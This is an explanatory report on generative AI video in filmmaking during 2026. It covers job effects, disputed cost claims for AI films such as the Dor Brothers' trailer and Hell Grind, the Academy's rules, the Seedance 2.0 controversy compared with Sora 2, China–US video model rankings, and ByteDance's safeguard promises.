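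Correcting AI output can use up the money it saves. The owner of an effects company told Otis College that a prominent television production had 15 artists fixing the output, and their wages cancelled out the savings. Better models should reduce this cost. The interviews are from late 2025 and early 2026, so they mostly describe older tools.

In the Census Bureau data that Otis College used, 43% of US film and sound-recording businesses reported using AI, about twice the rate for all businesses. Several production studios used it mainly for office work such as email and billing. In *Hollywood's AI war cools off*, Snow (2026) described studios and creative workers moving from resisting AI to cautiously adopting it.

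The public record probably understates AI's use. One video editor told Otis College that they kept quiet about using AI for fear of seeming expendable. Robinson alleged in February that streaming services were hiding AI in programmes people already watched, though The A.V. Club quoted no examples from him.

### Which work is at risk, and how soon

The strongest evidence concerns repetitive post-production tasks with an obviously correct result. Otis College's interviewees said AI could already reliably handle these:

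- rotoscoping, which means tracing a person or object frame by frame to separate it from the background
- removing stunt wires from a shot
- labelling and sorting footage
- changing the length of a piece of music
- increasing an image's resolution

None of the interviewees described AI replacing an entire role. But if AI does half of an assistant's work in a few minutes, an employer may hire one assistant instead of two, or none. One editor said there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor and that AI tools were suggested instead. The assistant is out of work even if the budget cut came first and AI was only the excuse.

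The jobs most likely to shrink over the next few years are therefore junior ones, such as assistant editors, junior compositors (who combine separate images into one shot) and script readers. Otis College did not find this happening on a large scale by early 2026. Losing these jobs could have effects that outlast the savings, because people learn the trade in them. TheWrap's *Could AI Kill Off Hollywood's Talent Pipeline?* gives the example of the writer Van Robichaux, who got his agent because an assistant read his script and passed it on. That assistant later became a producer on *The Brutalist*.

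Effects artists who build backgrounds, water and destruction are probably next, along with crews on low-budget commercials. The technology to replace some of their work exists, but the employment data don't yet isolate its effect. Stunt performers and actors in minor roles face a similar risk, though the union's contract reduces it on studio productions until June 2030.

Camera, lighting and set crews have already lost many jobs, mainly because studios are making less or filming elsewhere. IATSE, the union that represents many of them, accepts AI as a tool so long as its members don't lose jobs, according to Duke University. Generated footage would threaten these crews much more than AI editing does, because it doesn't need a crew to film it. There is no good basis for predicting when that might happen. Established writers and directors seem safer for now, since even the one-person film Reese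 predicts would need someone with the talent to make it.

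## Filmmakers who took up AI video, and the claim of a $200 million film made in a day

The supposed $200 million film made in a day was a trailer about three minutes long, which the Dor Brothers, a Berlin video studio, released on Monday 16 February 2026, five days after Robinson's post. The $200 million was a guess at what a film with such images would once have cost. Several full-length AI films appeared later in the year. One cost tens of thousands of dollars, and about 31 people spent a year making the one that reached American cinemas. Reviews of the films ranged from mixed to very negative.

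### The *Apex* trailer

The studio wrote on X that it had "just made a $200,000,000 AI movie in just one day". PJ Media's *$200 Million Movie in a Day?* (2026) disputed this because the video was only a trailer for something called *Apex*. Its columnist thought the effects were probably as good as those in the latest Marvel film, but he noticed palm trees in New York and did not consider the AI heroine an Oscar contender. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, described the video as a science-fiction story with explosions and a city in ruins, and reported the studio's claim to have used no cameras, actors or sets.

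In *Are. We. Paying. Attention. Yet??*, the entertainment site Netflix Junkie credited the video to Seedance 2.0. That is plausible, since the model had just come out, but the Dor Brothers don't appear to have confirmed it. How much they spent is also unclear.

The Dor Brothers already had experience making AI videos. The New York Times' *How a video studio embraced AI and stormed the internet*, a 2025 profile, describes how founder Yonathan Dor made videos with film crews and large budgets before he discovered an AI image generator in early 2022. In Creative Bloq's *They made Trump a gangster, but there's more to The Dor Brothers*, he said the studio could finish a satirical video within a day of the event it mocked.

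Film professionals disagreed about the trailer. The actor Zachary Levi, star of *Shazam!*, responded with "Are. We. Paying. Attention. Yet??", and the Indian director Ram Gopal Varma wondered what the end of films would look like if this wasn't it. *Ram Gopal Varma On Viral $200M AI Film Claim* (Kulkarni, 2026) reported that one of Varma's followers answered that people would always value effects made by hand, while another was pleased that anyone could now become a filmmaker. It also quoted the director Rajkumar Hirani, who was excited about AI but warned that a complete AI film still takes "considerable effort".

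### What $200 million would have bought

The "one day" part of the claim is believable. Kévin Mendiboure, who made the AI short *Catacombs*, averaged about four and a half minutes per generation. At that pace, one person working for 24 hours could generate 320 clips. If each lasted 15 seconds, that would be 80 minutes of footage, about 27 times the length of a three-minute trailer. At Seedance 2.0's listed price of $4.50 per clip, generating them would cost $1,440.

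AI studios discard most of what they generate. According to DeepLearning.AI's *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, the agency Genre.ai needed 300 to 400 clips for one advertisement.

The $200 million part is much harder to defend. A two-hour film with that budget costs an average of $1.67 million per minute, so three minutes would account for $5 million. A trailer usually includes the most expensive shots, which could raise the figure several times over, but not to the cost of the whole film. The budget of such a film also pays for many things a trailer doesn't need:

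| What the budget pays for | What the *Apex* trailer did about it |
|---|---|
| Story rights and a full script | Needed only enough story for three minutes |
| Director, producers and stars | Used synthetic actors, with no star to draw an audience and no performance to sustain for two hours |
| Sets, locations, costumes and camera crew | Replaced them with generated images |
| Stunts and visual effects | Replaced them, with mistakes such as the palm trees |
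| Editing, sound and music | Needed three minutes of each |
| Insurance, legal clearance and cinema copies | Avoided most of this by posting on X |

Using AI only for the effects would save much less than the whole budget. If effects take up a quarter of the $200 million and AI makes them 90% cheaper, the studio would save $45 million and the film would still cost $155 million.

Even if the estimate of what the images would once have cost is accurate, their value depends on what people will pay for them. *Obsession*, a horror film by the 26-year-old director Curry Barker, cost $750,000 and earned more than $300 million, over 400 times its budget, according to Fortune (2026). Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* cost $250 million and took $264 million in its opening weekend, which Fortune attributed largely to the audience's trust in Nolan's name. If anyone can make the *Apex* shots for about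 $1,440, no buyer has reason to pay much more for them.

### Films that used AI in 2026

Several filmmakers used AI for much longer works. Some had started before Robinson's post, so the clip can't have prompted all of them.

| Project | Tool | What AI supplied | Cost or saving claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hell Grind*, by the US company Higgsfield | Mainly Seedance 2.0 | A 95-minute film | Higgsfield: $500,000 instead of about $50 million |
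| *Odysseus: The Fall*, by Ash Koosha of Fountain 0, London | Kling | The images of a 135-minute film | Fountain 0: a budget in the mid five figures |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, by Zack London and Fable Studios | Not identified | Every image, with human voices and music | London: scenes that would otherwise be "prohibitively expensive" |
| *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, by Doug Liman | Not identified | Locations, and changes to performances | First budgeted at nearly $300 million |
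| *Critterz*, by Nik Kleverov of Native Foreign | OpenAI's Sora, until it closed | Most of a feature film | No figure |
| *Apartment*, by CJ ENM of South Korea | Google Cloud's AI tools | Every setting, around real actors | Google Cloud: a fraction of the usual cost |

*Hell Grind* is the most direct successor to the Cruise–Pitt clip because it used the same model. TechNode (2026) reports that ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, premiered the film on 21 May at its own AI showcase during the Cannes film festival. Higgsfield says that 15 people made it in 14 days. Generating 95 minutes of video once would cost $1,710 at Seedance 2.0's listed price, so almost all of the $500,000 must have gone on repeated attempts, wages and other expenses. The comparison with a $50 million film has the same weakness as the Dor Brothers' claim, and it comes from a company that sells AI filmmaking tools.

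Reviewers did not think the film was comparable to a $50 million production. Fortress of Solitude, an entertainment site, called it "cold, lifeless, boring, unoriginal, and cheap". Barlow (2026) concluded in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* that Hollywood could stop worrying for now, even though he attended the London premiere as Higgsfield's guest.

Koosha's film comes closer to the one-person production that Rhett Reese predicted, though it does not show that such a film could pass for a Hollywood release. Koosha made the 135-minute film largely alone in three months, using his own face for Odysseus and the likenesses of twelve people he recruited through his network. Fstoppers, a photography site, reported that Fountain 0 announced the film three days before *The Odyssey* opened and planned to rent it for $9.99 on its own website. At least one early response called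 it "rancid slop".

*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction anthology film, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) called it the first fully AI film to get a major cinema release. London told CBS that his team had worked 60-hour weeks for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). If all 31 people had kept to that schedule, they would have worked 96,720 hours, or about 46 years of full-time work for one person. The true total is probably lower, because few people stay on a production from start to finish, but it would still be far more than the Dor Brothers' one day. Camp's *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (2026) described the first reviews as mixed.

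Other productions filmed real actors and used AI to generate their surroundings. Google Cloud, which supplied the tools for the 60-minute horror film *Apartment*, says CJ ENM filmed the actors on a green-screen stage in four days. Liman's film takes a similar approach, though TheWrap's *Doug Liman’s AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* called it "fully-generated". The article described outrage and fear in response to a report from the set, shortly after Disney laid off 1,000 people.

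Warner Bros. also tried AI in its advertising, promoting *The End of Oak Street* in August with AI-generated videos, including one of podcasting dogs and another of dinosaurs attacking people. TheWrap reported that one commenter wrote that the dog video had "actually damaged the odds I will be seeing" the film. Six months before the campaign, Warner had accused ByteDance of infringing its copyrights. A studio can consistently object to the unauthorised use of its characters and still use AI to advertise its own film.

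### Could a prompt replace a water simulation?

Robinson claimed that a prompt could replace seven months of water simulation on a Marvel film, a narrower claim than the Dor Brothers made. He told The Times that he wanted to jolt the industry, not declare cinema dead.

His argument works best for a single background shot, where the wave only has to look believable. A film often needs the same wave from several angles, breaking at the moment an actor turns around. With a simulation, artists can keep the wave and move the camera. A video model may produce a different wave each time, although reference files and editing tools reduce the problem. The director may also want the wave to arrive half a second later with nothing else changed. Comparing seven months with the minutes needed for one video is unfair because the seven months covers many shots and many rounds of such corrections.

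Still, filmmakers who can't afford a simulation may be happy with an AI-generated wave that is harder to control. Netflix also cited cost as a reason for using AI to create a building collapse in *The Eternaut*.

### The 4K trial with 20 studios and directors

ByteDance pursued professional filmmakers more directly in October 2026, when Volcano Engine offered a 4K version of Seedance 2.5 to 20 studios and directors around the world. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, which matters on a cinema screen. TMTPost's *火山引擎启动Seedance 2.5 4K 企业试用*, a Chinese report of 22 October, reported that ByteDance granted access only for specific works. The model was already in use on 20 works, including a film from a major international franchise and a production due on Chinese satellite television in November. One film studio in the trial said the price was lower than it had expected.

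EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) treated the 20 users and the 20 works as separate groups. The groups probably overlap heavily, because each user needed a particular work to get access.

ByteDance promoted the 4K model partly for its acting, a weakness of earlier AI video. In *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 4K 模型*, 杨 (2026) relayed the company's account that film customers had tested the model on dialogue scenes and found small facial reactions easier to read. Nobody seems to have published those tests.

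By 18 November the model was also available on Jimeng, ByteDance's Chinese video site. *即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线* (2026), from the technology outlet 爱范儿, tried it there on commercial jobs such as an advertisement for a mechanical watch. The reviewer noted that generating directly in 4K avoids a separate enlarging step, which can introduce flaws.

It is unclear whether the satellite broadcast went ahead in November, and ByteDance does not appear to have named the studios or the franchise film. The trial therefore shows that professionals are interested but doesn't yet provide a finished film to judge the model by.

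### What the Academy allows

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, permits AI in filmmaking but reserves some awards for people. It set out the restrictions on 1 May 2026 in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026):

- **Acting:** only credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" are eligible.
- **Writing:** a human must have written the screenplay.
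- **All films:** the Academy may ask how the filmmakers used generative AI and how much of the authorship was human.

Producers must also sign an "Affidavit of Human Origin", according to The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars*. AI is still allowed in effects, sound and editing. PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026) quotes the Academy's position that such tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, though voters should consider how central a human was to the work.

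A film starring Robinson's versions of Cruise and Pitt could not win either man an acting award, because neither performed the role. Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated actress, could not win one either, for the same reason, for the feature announced in CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. Liman's film could be a harder case, because real actors performed in it and AI then altered the results. The rules don't specify how much alteration is too much.

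Fable entered the film *Gods Don't Give Gifts* for the Oscar for best animated feature and planned billboards and advance screenings for Academy members, according to Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026). In November the Academy ruled it ineligible because its rules define animation as a human craft. The film is not among the 38 titles in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026). Its producer intended to appeal, according to El Khyat's *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (2026).

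The Academy's rules will have little effect on ordinary uses of AI. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) points out that the technology is already common and that the Academy lets voters decide whether people directed the creative work. The public may prefer stricter rules. In a British YouGov poll cited by Duke University, 48% of respondents accepted some use of AI in filmmaking and 39% did not, but more agreed than disagreed that films using it should be ineligible for major awards.

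Distributors have been fairly open to AI films. The MPA, which led the campaign against ByteDance and runs the American film-rating system, rated *Gods Don't Give Gifts* R. Some large cinema chains have agreed to show the film when it opens widely on 22 January 2027, Inquisitr reported, citing The Hollywood Reporter. Netflix does limit AI use in its own productions. In 2025, it told producers to disclose planned uses of generative AI and to get written approval before putting the output in finished footage or copying a performer's likeness.

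*Hell Grind* premiered at ByteDance's own event in Cannes, so the screening doesn't show whether the festival's selectors would accept such a film.

### The adopters' reasons and the replies

Saving money is the most obvious reason for filmmakers to use AI. Prof G Media described an industry already under pressure to spend less: Disney has been cutting its content budget since 2023, and Netflix's output of original films has fallen to an eight-year low. A Hollywood cinematographer can cost $30,000 a week. The film critic Bleasdale replied that we may learn more from a low price about the seller than about the film. He called *Hell Grind* a "95-minute sizzle reel", or promotional video, for Higgsfield, a company valued at $1.4 billion that needs more customers. It only had to be "cheap and good enough". This is a strong objection to treating the film as evidence of artistic progress, but other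 filmmakers may still save money by using AI.

Dor and London said they took up AI video for the creative freedom. Dor told Creative Bloq that AI filmmaking is "freedom of creative expression", and London said it let his team attempt scenes they could never have afforded. Critics reply that the results so far are rather familiar. Before the Cruise–Pitt clip appeared, the distinguished director Darren Aronofsky's studio had released two three-minute episodes of *On This Day… 1776*, a mostly AI-generated series about the American Revolution. Futurism's *Independence Slop* could not "in good conscience" recommend them. The episodes are some evidence against Reese's prediction that talent would make the difference, but they total only six minutes and were made with older models.

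Kleverov argued that filmmakers should learn the tools because the industry is already adopting them. In Masters of Scale's *OpenAI’s Critterz blowback*, he complained that people were "pre-boycotting" his film before it existed. 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* took the opposite view, arguing that the collapse of Disney's deal with OpenAI showed people don't want AI slop on a service they pay for. But OpenAI closed Sora before Disney's subscribers had much chance to accept or reject the videos. The closure is better evidence that filmmakers risk losing the tools they depend on. In Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI killed the tool behind this AI film*, Kleverov explained that he had to rebuild his production when Sora disappeared.

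Filmmakers also risk their reputations. Ariel Vromen, an Israeli director who has worked with Kevin Costner and Gal Gadot, said in *Israeli director Ariel Vromen* (Kaminer, 2026) that Hollywood began "canceling" him after Donald Trump posted a video about Gaza that Vromen had helped make. Politics probably mattered at least as much as AI in his case.

London defended his film by emphasising how many people had worked on it, and told CBS that he hadn't simply "clicked a button" to get a movie. In the same broadcast, Steven Zeitchik, an editor at The Hollywood Reporter, worried that filmmaking was moving from a human using a tool to "the machine driving the train". London's defence is a good answer to the charge that he did no work, but it weakens the economic case for AI, because the more skilled people a film needs, the less money AI saves.

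## Why the clip became a story about China

Seedance 2.0 was the only Chinese element of the Cruise–Pitt clip. Robinson, an Irishman living in Los Angeles, posted the video on an American website, and both stars are American. But because the model was Chinese, American critics had a foreign opponent and Chinese commentators had a success to celebrate. The model's origin probably affected what people said about the clip more than what the studios did. The studios treated ByteDance more harshly than they had treated OpenAI four months earlier, but Seedance's weaker protection of actors' likenesses and ByteDance's lack of business ties with Hollywood explain much of the difference.

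### How Americans described the model

Rivkin called Seedance 2.0 "the Chinese AI service" in the first sentence of his statement, which the Motion Picture Association (2026) published on 12 February. He hadn't described OpenAI as American in October, but an American trade body would rarely mention a domestic company's nationality.

Some journalists emphasized China more. The A.V. Club ran the headline *Disney is extremely mad at China's new plagiarism machine*, although the article also implied that American companies had plagiarism machines of their own. Axios wrote that Chinese models tend to be cheaper and faster and have "less regard" for American copyrights and likenesses. It gave no comparison to support the claim about rights, and several American AI companies were facing copyright lawsuits at the time.

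Foreign outlets used the same framing. The South China Morning Post called the model Chinese without naming it in its headline, *Hollywood shaken by Brad Pitt-Tom Cruise fight video made with Chinese AI*. In Israel, Ynet's *China delivers another ‘DeepSeek moment’* presented the videos as part of a race between China and the United States.

### The comparison with DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese start-up that released a language model called R1 in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as some of the best American models, and DeepSeek had apparently spent far less on developing it. This undermined the common assumptions that American companies were comfortably ahead and that progress required enormous spending on chips. The American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Some Americans called R1's release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that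 shocked the United States in 1957.

A year later, people in China and investors elsewhere were looking for a successor to DeepSeek (Baptista, 2026, *ByteDance's AI Video Generator Creates Another DeepSeek Moment*). Seedance seemed to fit. It also came out just before the Spring Festival, the Chinese New Year holiday, and was cheap to use. One user made a two-minute science-fiction film for 330.6 yuan (about $45), according to Asia Society's *China 5*. Chinese AI shares rose by up to 20% after the release.

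The comparison with DeepSeek has limits. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, while ByteDance kept Seedance on its own servers. ByteDance was already one of the world's most valuable private companies, so its success in building a leading model was less surprising. It hasn't published what Seedance cost to develop, and the $45 for the film is only what one customer paid.

Ray Seilie, a lawyer interviewed for TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*, suggested that China might have been advertising its technical strength, as he thought it had with DeepSeek. A simpler, commercial explanation for the release date is that hundreds of millions of Chinese people spend much of the holiday on their phones. Asia Society reported that Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba were spending billions of yuan to attract them to AI products.

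### Enthusiasm in China

The state-run newspaper Global Times praised Seedance in an editorial on 11 February, the same date as Robinson's post, so the celebration in China did not begin as a reply to Hollywood. *Seedance 2.0 showcases both the ‘fertile ground’ and the ‘highlight moments’* (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, 2026), which carries the full text, claimed that the model had inspired "a wave of admiration for China within Silicon Valley". It credited national planning, a population of 602 million generative AI users, and data policies that supplied Seedance with "diverse, high-quality training datasets". It did not discuss who owned the films and videos in those datasets, which became Hollywood's main complaint.

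The editorial also presented the release as simultaneous in China and abroad, because the trial website came in nine languages. Five days later, AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) still described the model as being in limited testing in China.

Many people clearly enjoyed the videos, even if state newspapers are a poor guide to public opinion. Baptista reported that Seedance hashtags on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, attracted tens of millions of clicks. Beijing Daily, another state-owned paper, started one that read "from DeepSeek to Seedance, China's AI has succeeded". One two-minute video, which like Robinson's used two American celebrities for a joke, showed the rapper Ye and Kim Kardashian speaking and singing in Mandarin in an imperial Chinese palace. About a million people watched it.

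Some professionals in games and film were enthusiastic too. Feng Ji, who runs the video-game company Game Science, said the "childhood" of AI-generated content was over. TechNode (2026) reported that the team behind Yuen Woo-ping's martial-arts film *Blades of the Guardians* used Seedance to help make its end-credit sequence. Yuen, who choreographed the fights in *The Matrix*, hoped AI would go on to support high-level action design, the kind of work the Cruise–Pitt clip seemed to threaten.

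Chinese producers also had an immediate commercial use for the model. They make many micro-dramas, which are series with very short episodes for phones, and were already using AI video on a large scale. A cheap model with uneven acting is much more useful for these series than for a $200 million film.

### Jia Zhangke's film

Jia Zhangke, the director of *Ash Is Purest White* and one of China's most respected filmmakers, made a short film with Seedance for the new year. In 2024 he had already been one of nine directors who agreed to make short films with Kuaishou's video generator, Kling, according to TechNode (2024).

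In *Jia Zhangke's Dance*, a supposedly real Jia talks to an AI version of himself. TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked* (2026) explains that both are AI-generated. The two walk through recreated scenes from Jia's earlier films. At the end, the AI Jia suggests going to see "the new era", and the other replies, "This is my work", according to Dao Insights' *Doubao and Jia Zhangke test AI filmmaking with Seedance 2.0 short film*.

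Jia wrote that he was not worried about technology replacing film, since the camera had once been an unsettling invention too. But The Asia Business Daily's *ByteDance launches AI model that generates movie-quality videos* reported that he has also said making a film may require only a director. The two remarks are compatible if authorship matters most. They are less reassuring for the actors, camera operators and set builders whom such a director would no longer hire.

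TechRadar's columnist found the conversation in Jia's film a little stilted but far more human than the Cruise–Pitt fight, which she called slop. The film is also much easier to defend, because Jia used his own face and returned to his own films. But it was good publicity for ByteDance, and Dao Insights described the project as an attempt to present Seedance as a tool for serious filmmakers. The film is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese directors in general thought.

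### Objections in China

Some of the first complaints came from the Chinese-speaking film world. After the test release, a video of the Hong Kong comedian and director Stephen Chow fighting Bruce Lee received more than a thousand likes. Chow's agent, Chris Chan, asked on a Chinese social media platform whether such videos infringed copyright and whether the platform let users publish them without oversight. He believed the videos' creators had already profited, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

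ByteDance soon stopped accepting photographs and videos of real people as the main reference. The Standard linked this to worries about celebrity videos, while Asia Society linked it to a case in which the model reproduced someone's voice from a photograph alone. Both may have contributed, and in either case ByteDance was responding to complaints in China.

No major Chinese studio or actors' organisation appears to have campaigned against Seedance as the MPA and SAG-AFTRA did. Chinese performers may still have been unhappy about it, but they have no independent union comparable to SAG-AFTRA, and criticising a product that state newspapers were treating as a national achievement could have been awkward.

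### The senators' letter

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, on 16 March. They told him to shut Seedance down immediately, add meaningful safeguards and remove unlicensed works from the company's data (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). Their first example was the "brawl between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt that never happened".

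The senators treated the dispute as a matter of national policy. They cited China's record of piracy and its place on the US government's "Priority Watch List" for intellectual property. They also argued that the launch showed both ByteDance and "the Chinese government" were unwilling to obey American law, but gave no evidence that the government was involved in the launch. Elsewhere in the letter, they described ByteDance's conduct as part of a larger trend among AI companies, a complaint that applies to American companies too.

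Some of the senators' claims were doubtful. They accused ByteDance of introducing Seedance into American markets, but the model had not officially launched there, and ByteDance had just suspended its global rollout, according to Engadget's *Senators tell ByteDance to shut down Seedance 2.0 AI video app 'immediately'*. They also repeated a user's claim that the model had copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents. At the $0.30 per second that ByteDance later charged for 720p video, nine cents would buy 0.3 seconds.

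Two senators cannot order ByteDance to shut down Seedance, and the company does not appear to have replied publicly. It later added Seedance to CapCut for paying users in several regions, including the United States, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

ByteDance was already a target in Washington. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring it to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, because legislators feared that the Chinese government could use the app for spying or propaganda. ByteDance gave up control of that business in January 2026, weeks before Seedance 2.0 appeared, but Seedance remained a ByteDance product. Politicians also had less immediate leverage over Seedance because it had few American customers to lose in March, whereas a large part of the country used TikTok.

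### What happened with Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, its video model and app, on 30 September 2025. Users quickly made videos of famous characters, including one of SpongeBob SquarePants preparing illegal drugs. OpenAI allowed copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. Its policy required real people to agree before users could generate their voices or faces, but some still generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission.

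The talent agencies objected immediately. WME told OpenAI that all its clients were opting out, and CAA demanded control, permission and compensation for its clients, according to eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*.

OpenAI began to change course within three days. In *Sora update #1*, chief executive Sam Altman promised copyright owners "more granular control" over characters, similar to the opt-in rule for people. He also offered to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear, and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through. He posted the update on Friday 3 October, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app* (2025).

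| | Sora 2 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 30 September 2025, by invitation | 7 February 2026 as a test in China, officially on 12 February |
| Company's first promise to Hollywood | 3 October | 15 February |
| MPA's first statement | 6 October | 12 February |
| What the MPA wanted | "Immediate and decisive action" on infringement | An immediate end to infringement |
| Actors' union | Joint statement with OpenAI on 20 October | Condemnation on 13 February |
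| Cease-and-desist letters | None from the MPA | One from the MPA and five from studios by 20 February |

The MPA took six days to comment on Sora 2. It commented on Seedance on the day of the official launch, five days after the test release. TheWrap considered the speed of the response the only real difference between the two disputes, but the gap is only one day when counted from the test release.

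The tone and the legal steps differed more. In the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), Rivkin insisted that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, but he could cite a promise from Altman. He had no such promise from ByteDance when he accused it of infringement on a massive scale. The studios then sent ByteDance formal letters of complaint, whereas most of them had pressed OpenAI quietly.

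The union's dispute with OpenAI ended in cooperation. OpenAI "expressed regret" and described its stronger protections in a joint statement with Cranston and the agencies, published by SAG-AFTRA (2025). MPR News (2025) reported that OpenAI also joined the union and the agencies in supporting the NO FAKES Act. In December Disney agreed to license its characters for Sora.

### Did nationality make the difference?

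Nationality does not seem to have decided how the studios treated AI companies. Disney and Universal had already sued both an American company, Midjourney, and a Chinese one, MiniMax. No major studio appears to have sued ByteDance, perhaps partly because a judgment would be hard to enforce in China. American commentators could also be harsh about OpenAI. A writer in Fortune (2025) compared its conduct to "the renegade spirit of Napster", the file-sharing service that record companies sued in 1999.

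Weaker safeguards are a better explanation, particularly for the union's anger. OpenAI's consent rule for likenesses failed in Cranston's case, but he and the union could ask the company to enforce it. ByteDance had restricted uploaded photographs, but its model still produced convincing versions of Cruise and Pitt. ByteDance's first promise was much vaguer than Altman's, and a spokesperson would not tell TheWrap what the new safeguards were.

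The difference in safeguards was smaller for film characters, because OpenAI and ByteDance both launched first and dealt with the copyright owners afterwards. Business ties probably mattered more here. OpenAI already had relationships with media companies and could offer them money and publicity. ByteDance had few, and TikTok competed with films and television for people's time. TheWrap called ByteDance "a far easier foil", and a person familiar with the studios' thinking called it "public enemy No. 1". Disney also had its Sora licence to protect.

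The quality of Seedance's output also contributed. David Kwok, who runs an animation studio in Singapore, told the BBC that Seedance's complex action looked more realistic than its competitors' (quoted in Gong, 2026, *China Pulls Ahead in AI Video Race*). A more realistic fight scene is a greater threat to stunt performers and effects artists, whichever country the model comes from.

The studios had also seen OpenAI change its policy under pressure. Publicly attacking ByteDance let them appear as defenders of actors and writers just as the 2026 labour talks began. They might have responded more forcefully to any company that repeated OpenAI's approach.

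These explanations overlap, and one case isn't enough to separate them fully. ByteDance's ties with Hollywood, for instance, are weak partly because it is Chinese. Its nationality had the clearest effect on the senators' letter, which relied on China's trade record as well as the videos. An American company with the same product and no allies in Hollywood would probably still have received letters from the studios.

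### Which country leads in video models?

Chinese companies led in AI video in the spring of 2026, but by less than some people claimed. In April, Seedance 2.0's lead on Arena meant winning about three in five direct comparisons with Google's Veo 3.1. That lead is too small to support the view of an American developer, quoted by Asia Society, that Chinese video models were "two full generations ahead" of publicly available American ones.

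In a June article for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Gong relayed the Financial Times' view that China had moved ahead in AI video. One reason was the data ByteDance and Kuaishou have from running two of the world's largest short-video platforms. OpenAI's decision to close Sora had also removed a major American competitor.

Google had retaken the lead on Arena by 5 November, when its Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash topped both of the site's video rankings, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 sixth and seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth in the following week's results, although its headline placed Chinese models in the top five.

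Other tests were kinder to Chinese companies. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, published these scores out of 100 for making video from an image on 23 October, as reported in 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026):

| Model | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | China | 71.46 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | United States | 67.38 |
| Wan 3.0 | China | 66.63 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | United States | 65.79 |
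| Seedance 2.5 | China | 64.63 |
| Kling V3 Pro | China | 64.06 |

SuperCLUE gave a model zero on any task it could not complete because of content rules, limits on real people or a maximum length. This lowered the scores of both Seedance and Gemini. Restrictions like those Hollywood had demanded can therefore lower a model's ranking, even if its pictures are just as good. The table also predates Google's November model.

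Neither country has a secure lead, and the rankings can change within a month. Chinese companies have more models near the top, though, and investors are still funding the competition among them. DoNews reported that Kling raised about 19.8 billion yuan in early November at a valuation of roughly $18 billion.

Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* raises a longer-term concern for the United States, that cheap video tools could reduce American stories' share of the world's attention. That is possible, but at least at first, a Chinese model was giving American celebrities and characters even more exposure, since the most famous Seedance videos of February starred Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt and Spider-Man.

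### ByteDance's shortage of chips

American export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Fortune (2024) reported that Chinese AI companies were rationing their services because they lacked computing power. According to Aesop Academy (2026), an educational site, ByteDance still could not buy Nvidia's best chips in large quantities in May 2026 and was also using Huawei and Qualcomm products. Even the Global Times editorial conceded that China had "shortcomings" in computing power.

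ByteDance built a model that led the rankings in April despite these limits, but they may matter more for how many people can use it. Engineers train a model once, while every clip a customer requests takes more computing. A company short of chips can make an excellent model and still have to charge more, make customers wait or delay a release.

Seedance also has to share ByteDance's chips with other projects. In August the company was training a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*. American companies also have to divide their chips among projects, though they have better ones.

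## ByteDance's safeguards, from the February promise to the August agreement

ByteDance kept at least part of the promise it made in February. Within six weeks it added blocks on real faces and film characters to the international version of Seedance 2.0, but it has not published figures on how often they fail. In August the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding with the company and praised its progress. As the two sides described it, the memorandum protects films and television series and doesn't mention actors' likenesses, so it may not cover a video like the Cruise–Pitt clip.

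### What ByteDance promised in February

The test version of Seedance 2.0 already blocked realistic faces in uploads, and ByteDance soon tightened that rule. But upload limits didn't stop the model from generating faces and characters it had already learned, and users kept making videos of both.

ByteDance answered Hollywood on Sunday 15 February, four days after Robinson's post. According to Ortutay (2026), the company was working to "strengthen current safeguards" and stop users from exploiting protected works or people's likenesses without permission. The promise covered both the studios' complaint and the actors'. ByteDance also blamed users, which the MPA soon disputed. The company gave no date and named no filter, and in March the European Commission's IP Helpdesk pointed out that ByteDance had not explained which safeguards it meant.

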